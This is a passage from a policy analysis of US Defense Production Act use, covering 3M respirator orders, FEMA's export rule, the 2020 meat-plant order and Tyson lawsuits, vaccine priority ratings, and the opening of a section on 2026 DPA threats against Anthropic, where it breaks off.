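| April | 35 million | Memorandum (2nd); FEMA rated orders (16th, 21st, 28th); first Title III contract (17th) | At least 21.7 million |
| May | – | Second Title III contract (1st) | Over 90 million |
| June | Nearly 50 million | – | Over 149 million |
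| July | – | Two more FEMA orders | 166.5 million |
| October | – | – | Over 228 million |
| December | Over 95 million | – | – |

3M's American plants probably made between 120 and 135 million N95s in April, May and June, assuming that May's output was between April's and June's. FEMA received at least 149 million respirators from Asia over the same period. The imports therefore more than doubled the supply that 3M could offer the country that spring, when new American machines were months away.

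By the end of the year, 3M's monthly output in the United States was about 74 million higher than before the outbreak. Its announcements allow a rough division of that increase:

- About 13 million came from steps 3M took between January and March, before the memorandum.
- Another 22 million came from an investment that 3M described on May 7 as already under way. The rise to 50 million a month in June was probably part of it, since 3M's chief executive, Mike Roman, had forecast that rise in the same week as the memorandum but before Trump signed it, according to AP's *Trump Orders 3M to Meet FEMA's Mask Needs*.
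- The remaining 39 million came from two Title III contracts, for which the government paid $76 million and $126 million.

Title III thus accounts for just over half of the increase, and the priority ratings account for none of it. This split may slightly overstate Title III's contribution, because 3M paid part of the cost of the new lines and had announced on April 6, before either contract, that it would raise its global output to 2 billion respirators a year within 12 months. After the contracts, it promised to reach the same total by the end of 2020. The federal money probably brought some of the new capacity forward by about three months and put more of it in the United States.

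Even with government money and a product it already made, 3M took until the end of 2020 to reach full output. It started building the first new lines in Wisconsin in May and says it installed them in ten weeks, its fastest installation ever. It added two more in Aberdeen, South Dakota, in November.

The ratings determined who received the respirators. HHS had signed its rated contract with 3M a week before the memorandum. GAO values the contract at $172.9 million, while 3M says it supplied the national stockpile with 172.9 million respirators under rated orders. The figures match, so either each respirator cost one dollar or someone confused dollars with units.

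The contract was probably one of five that HHS announced on March 21, for a total of about 600 million N95s over 18 months. The guarantee against unsold stock gave companies a reason to expand, which a rating alone would not have done.

Nobody has identified an American customer who lost respirators because of a rating. In April, 3M was sending 90 percent of its American output to health care and first responders, and the rest to critical industries such as food, drugs and energy. Other industrial users must have waited. But 3M describes this allocation as an arrangement with agencies and distributors, so the ratings may have had little to do with it.

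### FEMA's hold on exports

The day after the 3M memorandum, Trump signed another, *Allocating Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources to Domestic Use*, which directed FEMA to keep scarce medical supplies in the country. It led to the only allocation order in GAO's count. That order covered everyone who exported the listed goods, while the 3M memorandum concerned purchases from one company.

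FEMA wrote the order as a temporary rule, which took effect on April 7 and appeared in the Federal Register on April 10, according to Hogan Lovells' *FEMA releases exceptions to rule prohibiting exports of PPE* (2020). The rule covered N95 and other filtering respirators, air-purifying respirators, surgical masks and surgical gloves.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) held any export of a listed item while FEMA decided what to do with it. According to Thompson Hine's *FEMA Announces Additional Exemptions to Export Restrictions on Personal Protective Equipment* (2020), FEMA could return the goods for domestic use, buy them with a rated order, or let some or all of them leave the country. The hold resembles a directive, a type of allocation order.

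The rule took effect four days after the memorandum, while FEMA's first rated order to 3M took about two weeks. This is surprising because an allocation order normally needs more paperwork than a rating. The rule was faster partly because Trump had already made the scarcity finding for medical supplies on March 18, and FEMA did not have to negotiate a quantity, price or schedule with a supplier. Customs officers already at the border could also enforce it.

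The first version of the export limits had a single exemption, for American manufacturers with export agreements dating from before 2020. To qualify, a manufacturer had to have distributed at least 80 percent of its domestic production of the item in the United States over the previous 12 months, according to Faegre Drinker's *FEMA Exempts Additional Shipments From Its General Halt of PPE Exports*. On April 9, CBP issued internal guidance that exempted more shipments, such as those to Canada and Mexico. The guidance became public by accident while officials were still discussing the criteria, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

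FEMA's own list took effect on April 17. Miller & Chevalier's *FEMA Issues New Exemptions* counts ten categories, including:

- shipments to Canada and Mexico
- transfers within a company
- exports by nonprofits and nongovernmental organizations
- materials for making test kits abroad.

For ten days, then, exporters had one narrow formal exemption and a leaked memo to go by.

After April 17, the rule mostly affected commercial shipments outside North America. FEMA and CBP had said in a joint statement on April 8 that they were targeting brokers and distributors who were diverting equipment abroad (FEMA, 2020). The White House had also said on April 3 that manufacturers could still export when that was consistent with US policy, according to AdvaMed (2020), the medical device industry's trade association.

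The rule would probably have allowed 3M's disputed exports even without the agreement. 3M says it exports less than 10 percent of its American-made N95s to each of Canada and Latin America. If that was also true in early 2020, it was selling more than 80 percent in the United States and, given long-standing contracts, would have qualified for the original exemption.

FEMA revised the rule on August 10 and again on December 31. The second revision extended the rule to June 30, 2021, so it lasted almost 15 months. The list of goods changed with the shortages. By September 2020, the supply of latex and vinyl gloves had largely caught up with demand but the supply of nitrile gloves had not, and the December version covered nitrile gloves specifically. It also covered surgical N95s, surgical masks, the more protective grades of gown, and certain syringes and needles, according to OR Manager, a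 magazine for surgical departments.

It is unclear how much the rule kept in the country. GAO's November 2020 audit describes the rule but includes no count of the shipments CBP stopped or the items FEMA returned or bought. Given the exemptions, the direct effect was probably small compared with the 166.5 million respirators from 3M. The rule may also have discouraged brokers from trying to export, but nobody has measured that.

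FEMA had little precedent to follow, since the earlier allocation orders covered raw materials and dated from the Cold War or before. Agencies had also rarely used the Act for national emergencies. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April 2020 that a single agency, usually the Department of Defense, had generally used the Act for a specific project.

### The rules against hoarding

Section 102 of the Act, also in Title I, bans hoarding. Once the government designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than they reasonably need, or stockpile it to resell above the prevailing market price. The ban applies to individuals as well as companies, even if the government buys nothing.

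Trump gave HHS the power to designate scarce materials in Executive Order 13910, on March 23, 2020. Within days, HHS designated respirators, ventilators, masks, gloves, gowns, disinfectants and the drug hydroxychloroquine, among other items. HHS (2021) later extended the list and added certain needles and syringes.

The Department of Justice set up a task force and brought its first charges in April, against one New York resident on the 24th and two more people on the 28th. In one case, according to GAO, it seized over half a million pairs of gloves, more than 100,000 face masks, 10,000 gowns and almost 2,500 protective suits. A single flight from Shanghai had carried about 40 times as many respirators as the number of masks seized in that case.

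The law itself also weakened enforcement. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Act does not define when a price is "in excess of" the prevailing market price, which is hard to establish when a shortage pushes prices up every week.

### The cost abroad

3M's warning about retaliation was self-interested, since the company wanted to keep its foreign customers, but its own figures support the warning. 3M was making 35 million respirators a month in the United States and sending less than 10 percent to each of Canada and Latin America, so an export halt would have kept at most 7 million more a month in the country. The agreement with 3M brought in an average of about 55 million a month from plants abroad. A halt would have made sense only if the risk of losing those imports was very low, but some countries had already restricted exports.

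The comparison is limited because China, the country most able to cut off the imports, had no direct stake in deliveries to Canada. But Washington was asking China to release masks that Chinese hospitals could have used, and that request would have been harder to make while the United States was blocking exports to its neighbors.

The administration avoided the worst of this harm by accepting the April 6 agreement and then exempting Canada and Mexico from the export rule. The episode may still have changed how Canada bought respirators. In August 2020, 3M's Canadian subsidiary announced that it would start making N95s in Brockville, Ontario, with support from the federal and provincial governments. Canada might have wanted its own plant anyway, but the American attempt to limit exports gave it a reason to fund one.

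## The order to keep meat plants open

On April 28, 2020, three weeks after FEMA's export rule took effect, President Trump used the DPA again, this time to keep meat plants open. Beef and pork plants were closing or slowing down because COVID-19 was spreading among their workers. In Executive Order 13917, Trump told the Secretary of Agriculture, Sonny Perdue, to keep the plants operating. He addressed the order to Perdue, as he had addressed the GM memorandum to the Secretary of HHS, and Perdue never issued an order to any company, although some accounts treat the executive order as a command that forced the plants to stay open.

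### What the order contained

In *Executive Order 13917* (2020), Trump attributed the fall in output to outbreaks, which had cut production at some plants, and to "recent actions in some States," which had closed others completely. Closing one large beef plant, he wrote, could eliminate more than 10 million servings of beef in a day. He found in a single sentence that meat and poultry met the scarcity test in section 101(b), and he delegated the Title I powers over food to Perdue, with the usual exception for contracts of employment. Perdue was to take "all appropriate action" to keep processors running in line with safety guidance issued two days earlier by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator.

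Executive Order 13603 had already given the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) Title I powers over food. The new order added the scarcity finding and apparently let Perdue act without the separate written determination that Executive Order 13603 requires.

In a May 5 letter to companies (USDA, 2020), Perdue wrote that plants "should" follow the guidance, and that those without a reopening date should submit their safety protocols and reopen as soon as they could. "I exhort you to do this," he added, noting that further action under the Act was "under consideration". But in a letter to governors the same day, he said he had "directed" processors to use the guidance. A governor could easily have concluded from this that the plants were under a federal order, although the letter to companies contains no such direction.

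The department left open the possibility of issuing an actual order. It said on its website that it might order plants to fulfill their contracts if necessary, according to Chicken Check In's *USDA Updates FAQs to Address President Trump's Executive Order* (2020). It also signed an agreement with the Food and Drug Administration on "potential use" of the Act for other foods. Food Safety News' opinion piece *What does the Defense Production Act have to do with food?* (2020) predicted that USDA would probably never invoke its authority but that the message might influence the food industry anyway.

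The prediction about USDA was right. In April 2021, the U.S. Department of Justice told a federal appeals court that USDA had entered no contracts and issued no orders under the Act that required the industry to do anything (*Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Appellees*, 2021). The brief lists two USDA lawyers as counsel.

A rated order would probably not have produced much more meat. At a plant with half its workers out sick, it would only have determined which customers got the available meat.

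### Why output recovered

The table gives USDA's monthly production figures. The May figures come from Crimond (2020), in *Livestock Slaughter, June 2020*, and the June figures come from USDA's *Livestock Slaughter* (2020).

| Month (2020) | Red meat produced | Change from a year earlier | Cattle slaughter, change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | About 5.0 billion pounds | – | – |
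| April | 3.86 billion pounds | – | – |
| May | 3.76 billion pounds | Down 18% | Down 23% |
| June | 4.79 billion pounds | Up 10% | Up 2% |

Weekly slaughter fell further than the monthly figures suggest. At the end of April, slaughter of steers and heifers was as much as 41 percent below the previous year's level, according to USDA data in Farm Policy News' *A Closer Look at U.S. Meat Production from USDA's Economic Research Service* (2020). By the week ending June 13, the gap had narrowed to 4 percent. A USDA study found that hog slaughter in the main producing regions fell for three weeks in late April and early May and was back to 2019 levels by June.

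The table makes June 2020 look better than it was because the month had two more weekdays and one fewer Saturday than June 2019. Plants were still slaughtering 2 to 7 percent fewer cattle per day, depending on how one counts Saturdays. The cattle were also 52 pounds heavier on average, presumably because many had waited longer for slaughter.

There are good reasons to think that the return of workers explains most of the recovery in output, though the timing is also consistent with the order having worked. Output reached its low within days of the order and rose through May. On May 8, three days after his letters, Perdue announced that 14 large plants were reopening, seven of them Tyson's.

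In *U.S. pork processing capacity utilization rebounds*, USDA's own economists linked the rise in capacity use to infected workers who had recovered and gone back to work. The American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest farm lobby, likewise blamed the original drop on labor problems. Jayson Lusk's *Update on Meat and Livestock Markets* found that most beef and pork plants were still running 10 to 15 percent below the previous year after they reopened, because of social distancing and similar measures. If state closures had been the main constraint, lifting them should have brought output back faster.

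No state order closed Tyson's pork plant in Waterloo, Iowa. Local health officials had pleaded with Tyson to shut it, according to Legal Newsline's account of evidence in a later lawsuit, but Tyson kept it running until April 22 and then closed it for weeks. A federal order protecting plants from state closures would not have changed the decision to close.

The order may still have made states more reluctant to close plants. In a statement that day, USDA promised to work with state and local officials to ensure that they let plants operate. *COVID-19 Affected Hog Slaughter Volumes in 2020*, an article by USDA economists, reports that hog slaughter in the Midwest passed its 2019 level in June even though COVID-19 cases kept rising through the year. But plants had also changed how they worked by then, and the slaughter data cannot separate the effect of those changes from the effect of the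 order.

### Infections and deaths

More than 59,000 workers at Smithfield, Tyson, JBS, Cargill and National Beef caught the virus in the first year of the pandemic, and at least 269 died. These figures come from a May 2022 report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, as summarized by the trade magazine Feed Strategy. The nonprofit newsroom Investigate Midwest counted at least 400 deaths among meat plant workers through October 2021, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2022).

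On April 27, the day before the order, the industry had about 4,000 known infections and 27 known deaths, so most of the recorded infections came later. That does not show that the order caused them, since plants would probably have reopened without it and testing was scarce in April. But workers who returned in May went back to plants where the virus kept spreading.

### Food supply or a shield for companies

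The White House presented the order as a way to guarantee Americans a reliable supply of beef, pork and poultry. That concern was reasonable for beef and pork, since slaughter had fallen by more than a third, but it had much less basis for chicken. Lusk found that chicken processing stayed within 10 percent of the previous year's level, yet Trump's scarcity finding covered poultry too.

The House subcommittee's Democratic majority staff concluded that the industry wanted protection from health departments and lawsuits. They found that meat companies had "drafted and pitched" an executive order to the White House, as quoted in FERN's *Meatpackers drafted Trump order on meat plants during Covid-19*. ProPublica had already reported that the industry's trade group sent the administration a draft that closely resembled the final text, according to Truthout's *Meatpacking Industry Was Indifferent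 to Worker Safety Amid COVID, Report Shows*. According to the summary of the findings in Fortune's *Trump officials, meat companies knew workers were at risk for COVID-19* (2022), the companies knew that their workers were at high risk while they lobbied.

The most damaging evidence came from the industry's own emails. On May 22, 2020, an executive at Koch Foods, a chicken company, told a lobbyist that temperature screening was "all we should be doing". Ashley Peterson of the National Chicken Council agreed, writing, "Now to get rid of those pesky health departments!", according to Agri-Pulse's *Meatpackers used USDA to keep plants open despite COVID threat, report finds*.

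Trump gave the same motive on the day he signed the order, telling reporters that it would "solve any liability problems" and that Tyson had had some. An industry draft does not prove that the worry about food was insincere, because a company can want to stay open for both reasons. But the order's emphasis on state closures and its inclusion of chicken better fit the explanation that it was meant to shield companies.

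The order's text gave companies less than they had sought. It did not override state and local health authorities, but the subcommittee found that many companies behaved as if it had and insisted that only the federal guidance applied to them. It was unclear whether even a formal USDA order could have overridden a state shutdown. A lawyer wrote in The National Provisioner, an industry magazine, in June 2020 that very few cases had raised the question.

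After the families of Waterloo workers sued Tyson, its spokesman said the company was saddened by the deaths, that its "top priority is the health and safety of our workers", and that it had put safety measures in place (Fortune, 2020). In court, Tyson argued that the federal government had obligated it to help prevent a national food shortage, and that leaving supply to market forces "was not an option". The Justice Department replied that the government had left supply to market forces.

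### The order as a legal defense

The Waterloo families sued in Iowa state court in June 2020, accusing Tyson of negligence and of lying to workers about the risk. Tyson moved the cases to federal court under a law that protects people "acting under" a federal officer. To stay there, it had to show that it was carrying out a federal task and had a plausible federal defense, and it cited the DPA for both.

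The federal district court rejected both arguments. Three of the four workers had died before April 28, and the fourth was already on a ventilator, so the order came too late to explain what happened to them. The court also held that the Act's immunity clause, section 707, did not apply because no official had invoked the Act in connection with Tyson's conduct. In December 2021, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the decision to send the cases back to state court. The ruling was unanimous, according to Public Citizen, which represented some of the families. The appeals court described the federal statements as urging rather than directing, according to Midpage's *Hus Buljic v. Tyson Foods*.

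Texas workers brought similar cases, and Tyson argued that the order confirmed federal control over its plants. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in July 2022. In *Glenn v. Tyson Foods*, Judge Don Willett (2022) wrote that the order "had no immediate legal effect" and only delegated powers that the Secretary never used. These appeals were about which court should hear the cases, so neither appeals court decided what immunity a real DPA order would have given Tyson.

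The Justice Department's brief suggests that priority contracts for meat would have helped Tyson only in staying in federal court. Had USDA placed such contracts, Tyson "might well" have been able to claim that it was acting under a federal agency. The contracts probably would not have given Tyson immunity from workers' claims. The Eighth Circuit had held in an earlier case that section 707 covers only the risk that a priority order creates, which is that a company must break one contract to fill another. That protects a company from claims by customers whose deliveries are late, but probably not from claims by workers who catch a virus.

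Tyson still gained time, because the Eighth Circuit paused the state cases during the appeal. The question of where the families could sue was not settled until the Supreme Court declined to hear Tyson's petition in early 2023, as Investigate Midwest reported. State law then gave the company more protection than the DPA had. In May 2025, the Iowa Supreme Court ruled that workers' compensation law barred claims against Tyson itself but not claims against its executives and supervisors, according to The Gazette. That August, the Fifth Circuit revived a claim over another worker's death, holding that federal poultry law did not block it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tyson Foods Loses Appeal in Worker's Covid-19 Death Lawsuit* (2025).

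Trump later used the Act more openly to protect companies from lawsuits. The 2020 order never mentions section 707, but his February 2026 order on glyphosate, the weed killer in Roundup, "confers all immunity provided for in section 707", according to Thomas Gremillion's *The Round-Up Executive Order*. The Gazette reported that the next day, Iowa lawmakers discussed whether the order changed the need for a state law protecting pesticide makers from lawsuits. The immunity clause may add little if courts keep reading section 707 as a defense only against claims by customers whose orders were displaced.

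### Why the order could not bring workers back

The federal government could give meat workers permission to work, but it had no practical way to make them come in. Federal guidance listed food workers and almost 130 other job categories as critical infrastructure, but the list was not binding. Tyson printed letters that its Texas employees could show police if officers stopped them on the way to work. Vice President Pence urged food workers to "show up and do your job".

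Title I offered nothing stronger, since the priority power excludes contracts of employment and USDA never tried to use the allocation power on workers.

Companies had to rely on persuasion and pay. According to the families' evidence, Tyson emailed Waterloo workers urging them to keep coming in despite "stories about 'shelter in place'". The Texas plaintiffs allege that the company also offered a substantial cash bonus for three months of perfect attendance, and that this encouraged sick employees to come in. If so, the bonus may have worsened the outbreaks that kept others at home.

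At best, the order could keep a plant legally open, but output still depended on how many workers showed up. A meat plant can run at reduced speed with part of its workforce, as most did in May. An operation that depends on a few specialists who know a particular system, such as an AI developer's engineering team, could lose much more from a few absences.

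## Vaccine ratings and the customers they displaced

The government placed no rated orders for meat, but it placed dozens for vaccines. They came from Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of HHS and the Department of Defense that began in 2020 to develop and mass-produce COVID-19 vaccines. The ratings gave vaccine makers priority over other customers for filters, plastic bags and factory time. They are also the best evidence from the pandemic of how a rating harms those other customers.

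### What the ratings covered

GAO's *Agencies Are Taking Steps to Improve Future Use of Defense Production Act* (2021) counted 73 priority ratings for the pandemic response between March 2020 and September 2021. Twenty were for vaccine supplies, such as syringes, vials and manufacturing equipment. Another 17 were for vaccines and treatments, including six vaccine manufacturing contracts.

By the fall of 2020, the government had agreed to buy at least 100 million doses each of six vaccines, before anyone knew which would work. It paid most of the companies partly in advance, so they could equip plants and order supplies while their trials were still running. The trade economist Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, dates the ratings, all of them at the lower DO level:

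| Vaccine maker | First large order (2020) | Rating (2020) | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | August 11 | September 8 | 28 |
| Novavax | July 6 | September 10 | 66 |
| Johnson & Johnson | August 5 | September 21 | 47 |
| AstraZeneca | October 28 | October 28 | 0 |
| Pfizer | July 21 | December 22 | 154 |

Sanofi, the sixth company, had its rating by the end of the year.

Each company passed its rating on to its suppliers. Navy Captain Brian Durant, who led manufacturing for the program, called this "head-of-the-line" treatment. According to DVIDS's *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed's mission*, the military's own account, his staff would help a company trace a shortage back to whoever made a custom screw for one of its machines.

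The government also signed rated contracts directly with some suppliers, including Cytiva, which makes equipment for growing cells, and makers of glass vials, syringes and needles. In October 2020, Cytiva received $32 million to expand its output of mixer bags, cell culture media and bioreactors, the tanks in which cells produce vaccine ingredients. Officials also reserved factory time, including at a Michigan company that fills vials.

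Vaccine makers told GAO that the ratings helped them keep up a steady flow of supplies. Their accounts are useful, but the companies benefited from the ratings, and GAO had no comparison group. Even with the ratings, GAO reported in February 2021 waits of 4 to 12 weeks for items that took a week or less to ship before the pandemic. One vaccine maker warned GAO that ratings could limit supplies for other medicines, such as the seasonal flu vaccine.

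### Pfizer without a rating, and with one

Pfizer's case shows the value of a rating because the company went five months without one. It refused a rated contract in July 2020, when it agreed to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. The government would pay only on delivery, after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine, and had no right to station an official in Pfizer's plants.

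Refusing probably looked safe at the time. Moderna depended on contract manufacturers, which make drugs for many companies, and a rating could move it ahead of their other customers. Pfizer planned to make its vaccine in its own plants in Missouri, Massachusetts and Michigan. It made room there by moving some of its older medicines to outside manufacturers. But it still had to buy materials from many of the same suppliers as its rivals. The next steps came quickly:

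- **December 14, 2020:** Three days after the FDA authorized the vaccine, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, asked for help under the DPA in a CNBC interview.
- **December 22:** Pfizer sold the government another 100 million doses. The new contract had a DO rating for raw materials, consumables, repair parts and major assemblies. Priority for lipids, the oily molecules that enclose the vaccine's genetic material, was among the terms, according to a Washington Post report quoted by the Cato Institute.
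- **February 5, 2021:** The new Biden administration extended the priority to filling pumps and to filtration units that Pfizer needed to make the vaccine.
- **February 19:** The White House said it had used the Act to get Pfizer lipids, bags and filters. Bourla said the company had cut the time to make a dose from 110 days to 60, according to Good Morning America (2021).

Pfizer had a rating eight days after Bourla's public request, although the two sides had presumably been negotiating before then. Ratings for the pumps and filtration units took another 45 days, possibly because ratings for production equipment require extra authority.

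The number of doses the rating added is harder to estimate. In KFF Health News' *Invoking Defense Production Act Is Helping Boost Vaccine Supplies* (2021), President Biden says that the Act let Pfizer and Moderna deliver sooner by getting them more equipment. But Pfizer was also learning to run a new process, which would have cut production time anyway. Moderna had held a rating since September, while Pfizer went five months without one. Yet by the end of February, Pfizer's American plants had supplied 48 million doses, not far behind Moderna's 55 million.

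A hypothetical example shows why Pfizer still wanted a rating. Suppose a filter maker can produce 1,000 filters a week and its customers want 1,300. Three American vaccine makers hold rated orders for 700. Pfizer and a foreign vaccine maker, both unrated, want the other 600. After filling the rated orders, the supplier divides the remaining 300 filters between them in proportion to their orders, so each gets half of what it ordered.

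| Customer | Filters wanted per week | Received while Pfizer is unrated | Received once Pfizer has a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rated vaccine makers | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Pfizer | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Vaccine maker abroad | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Before it has a rating, Pfizer gets half the filters it needs, no matter how early it ordered. The rating moves Pfizer ahead of the foreign company, the only customer still without one, but not ahead of rated orders the supplier has already accepted. Pfizer's extra 100 filters all come from the foreign company's share, and the factory makes no more filters than before.

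### Tepezza

The clearest case of displacement involved Tepezza, a Horizon Therapeutics drug for thyroid eye disease, which can cause bulging eyes and double vision. Tepezza was then the only FDA-approved drug for the disease. Horizon relied on Catalent, a contract manufacturer with a plant in Bloomington, Indiana, to fill its vials, and had a contract for time on Catalent's lines.

On December 17, 2020, Horizon Therapeutics announced that Operation Warp Speed had ordered Catalent to prioritize vaccine production, and that Catalent had canceled guaranteed slots that Horizon had contracted for. The canceled slots were for that same month, according to Fierce Pharma's *Horizon faces Tepezza disruptions as manufacturer Catalent tapped for Warp Speed*. Horizon did not name the vaccine. Catalent was filling vials in Indiana for both Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, and S&P Global identified Moderna's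 vaccine as the one that took Horizon's place.

About 2,000 patients may have gone without Tepezza for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. A course is eight infusions, three weeks apart. Vicki Grant, a patient in Minnesota, had received six when the supply stopped. By the end of March, her vision was blurring again and she had given up driving on freeways. Horizon also postponed two clinical trials to the second quarter of 2021 (Horizon Therapeutics).

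Horizon still kept its 2020 sales forecast and sold $820 million of Tepezza that year. Section 707 would probably have protected Catalent from any claim for the lost slots, so patients had nobody to hold responsible for a delay that neither they nor Horizon could have prevented.

Supply returned in April 2021 because Horizon could make more vials in each manufacturing slot, not because it had moved back up the queue. The FDA allowed the increase on March 30, Eyewire reported in *Horizon Therapeutics to Resupply Market With Tepezza*. Horizon also began seeking approval for a second company to fill its vials.

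Giving the slots to a vaccine in the winter when COVID-19 hospitalizations peaked was easy to defend, and one of Tepezza's developers called the decision understandable. Nobody knows how often ratings forced such a choice, and Bown found no count of the contracts that suppliers broke because of the Act. The Tepezza shortage became public because a listed company had to explain it to its investors and patients. A smaller customer might have lost its slot without any announcement.

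### The Serum Institute and the "embargo"

The loudest complaints came from abroad. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, was producing AstraZeneca's vaccine and preparing to produce Novavax's. In March 2021, its chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, told a World Bank panel that a temporary US export ban could limit production, and that the Novavax vaccine needed bags and filters from the United States, according to The Wire Science's *SII Warns of Vaccine Supply Hit With U.S. Banning Raw Materials Export*. On April 16, he appealed to Biden on Twitter to "lift the embargo of raw material exports" (Fortune, 2021).

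Others made similar complaints, including the chief executives of Biological E., another Indian vaccine maker, and Germany's CureVac. In May, French President Emmanuel Macron called on the United States to end its export bans on vaccines and their ingredients, according to Common Dreams' *As EU Tells US to Export Covid Vaccine Doses Before Suspending Patents* (2021).

The US government replied that ratings were not an export ban, since suppliers could sell anyone whatever was left after filling rated orders. The government was right about the law. Bown calls the accusation "factually incorrect" and points to evidence that American exports were reaching the Serum Institute and other Indian vaccine makers. FEMA's export rule was still in force that spring, but it did not cover the bags and filters that Poonawalla was asking for.

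The difference between a priority rating and an export ban may not have mattered much to a customer at the back of the queue. In the filter example, the foreign vaccine maker receives nothing once Pfizer has its rating, even though no law stops the supplier from exporting. Poonawalla could have been right that he could not get his supplies, even if he was wrong about the embargo.

The evidence suggests that the ratings were not the main cause of the shortage. Demand had jumped everywhere at once. ABEC, which makes bioreactor bags and supplied the Serum Institute, said in May 2021 that its own lead time was 16 to 18 weeks but that customers reported waiting 10 to 12 months for bags. AstraZeneca's decision to use the same equipment in all 20 plants making its vaccine concentrated demand on one supplier. Bown and Bollyky (2021) argued that the rated contracts were a response to the shortages,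 not their cause, but that the contracts' secret terms let critics assume the worst.

The Serum Institute's output points the same way. In 2021, it made 40 percent more doses than all American plants combined, and nearly all of its doses were AstraZeneca's vaccine. Poonawalla's complaint was about the Novavax vaccine. He said the US restrictions halved the amount of it he could stockpile from April, according to The Tatva's *SII CEO Adar Poonawalla request POTUS to lift raw material export ban*. Nobody has confirmed his estimate. If it was right, American ratings were slowing one producer of the Novavax vaccine while helping another, because Novavax's US supply chain had a rating too.

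Washington responded by sending some supplies to the Serum Institute and CureVac in April and May. On June 3, 48 days after Poonawalla's appeal, it announced that it was removing the ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, none of which had a vaccine authorized in the United States. Jeff Zients, the White House's COVID-19 coordinator, said American suppliers could now "make their own decisions on which orders to fulfill first" (White House (2021)).

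The Associated Press expected the removal of priority ratings from some vaccines to ease shortages abroad, according to MarketBeat's *US OKs vaccine materials for more companies* (2021). FreightWaves, in *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines*, thought the effect might be small because the other vaccines kept their priority.

### When everyone has the same rating

By the end of 2020, a supplier of filters or bags could have had rated orders from six vaccine makers, their contract manufacturers and the makers of antibody treatments. These orders all had the same DO rating, and the formal rules rank equally rated orders by their dates, not by how many lives they would save.

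Officials therefore made many of the choices themselves. Military staff in Operation Warp Speed divided scarce materials among the manufacturers. The chief executive of MilliporeSigma, a major supplier, said in January 2021 that his company was in nearly daily contact with "colonels and majors", the drug companies and their contract manufacturers about which needs came first. Gregory Gillette, the program's senior counsel, said staff managed each rating together with the company and its suppliers, although people imagined that after an approval under the Act "everything magically runs itself".

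This depended on the officials' information, which had gaps. They could not know which vaccines would succeed, and the FDA would decide that independently of them. Until December 2020, they may not have known who Pfizer's suppliers were, because its first contract gave them little information about its production. They knew even less about plants in Europe and India. Bown concludes that their decisions on supplies for other countries were "almost certainly suboptimal".

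Some of the rated materials went into vaccines that Americans never used. By the end of 2021, the FDA had authorized none of the three vaccines that lost their ratings. At the Emergent BioSolutions plant in Baltimore, which made the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines, about 300 million doses were reportedly destroyed because of contamination or expiry. Backing six candidates was still reasonable as insurance against failure. But a supplier that could not fill both a rated order for Emergent and an unrated one from a well-run plant abroad had to fill Emergent's first.

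### What added capacity

A priority rating changes the order of a queue but adds no capacity by itself. It can help one company expand, as when Pfizer got its pumps, but only by moving that company ahead of other buyers of the same machines. The displacement is greatest where many customers share one facility, as they did at Catalent and do in a cloud provider's data centers.

Other measures increased the supply. Cytiva expanded with federal money, and in April 2021 the government gave another $13 million to Meissner, a filter maker. Pfizer nearly halved its production time. Tepezza became available again because of a regulatory decision about batch size.

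New production lines took longer to set up. In March 2021, the government invoked the Act and committed $269 million for Merck to help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Merck's vial-filling plant in Pennsylvania took seven months to start, and its plant in North Carolina, which was to make the vaccine itself, produced nothing that year.

Ratings may even have discouraged suppliers from expanding, because of the rule against charging more for rated orders. Bown argues that if suppliers expected the ratings to last and the price was too low, they had less reason to build new lines for demand that would fall after the pandemic. He offers this as a possibility and does not measure it. Several suppliers did announce expansions, including a $114 million investment by Pall in January 2021, so the price rule can't have stopped them all.

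American vaccine output grew more slowly than output elsewhere. The United States had supplied more than 250 million doses by the end of April 2021, but the European Union overtook it in May and India did in June. By the end of the year, European plants had made over 2.5 billion doses and American plants about 1 billion. Bown attributes part of the gap to the 2020 contracts, which gave the US government the first claim on doses made in the country. Vaccine makers did not know when their American plants would be free to export, and Pfizer and Moderna added much more capacity in Europe than in the United States.

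## The threats against Anthropic and Nvidia in 2026

The federal government first applied the DPA to AI in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required AI developers to report on how they trained their models, their model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the results of red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Biden relied on the Act's power to gather information, which is in Title VII, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

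The reporting requirement made developers send in information but did not restrict what they sold or to whom, so it was not a Title I order. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the 2023 order could help either side in a later dispute. The order makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but it doesn't show that every demand on such a company is lawful. Republicans had called the order's reporting requirement "overreach". In February 2026, a Republican administration threatened Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with what Rozenshtein took to be Title I of the Act.

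### The demand and the deadline

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed more than its commercial policy, including offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

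In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in every AI services contract.

The two sides traded emails and draft contract language for three months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a different reason for each prohibition:

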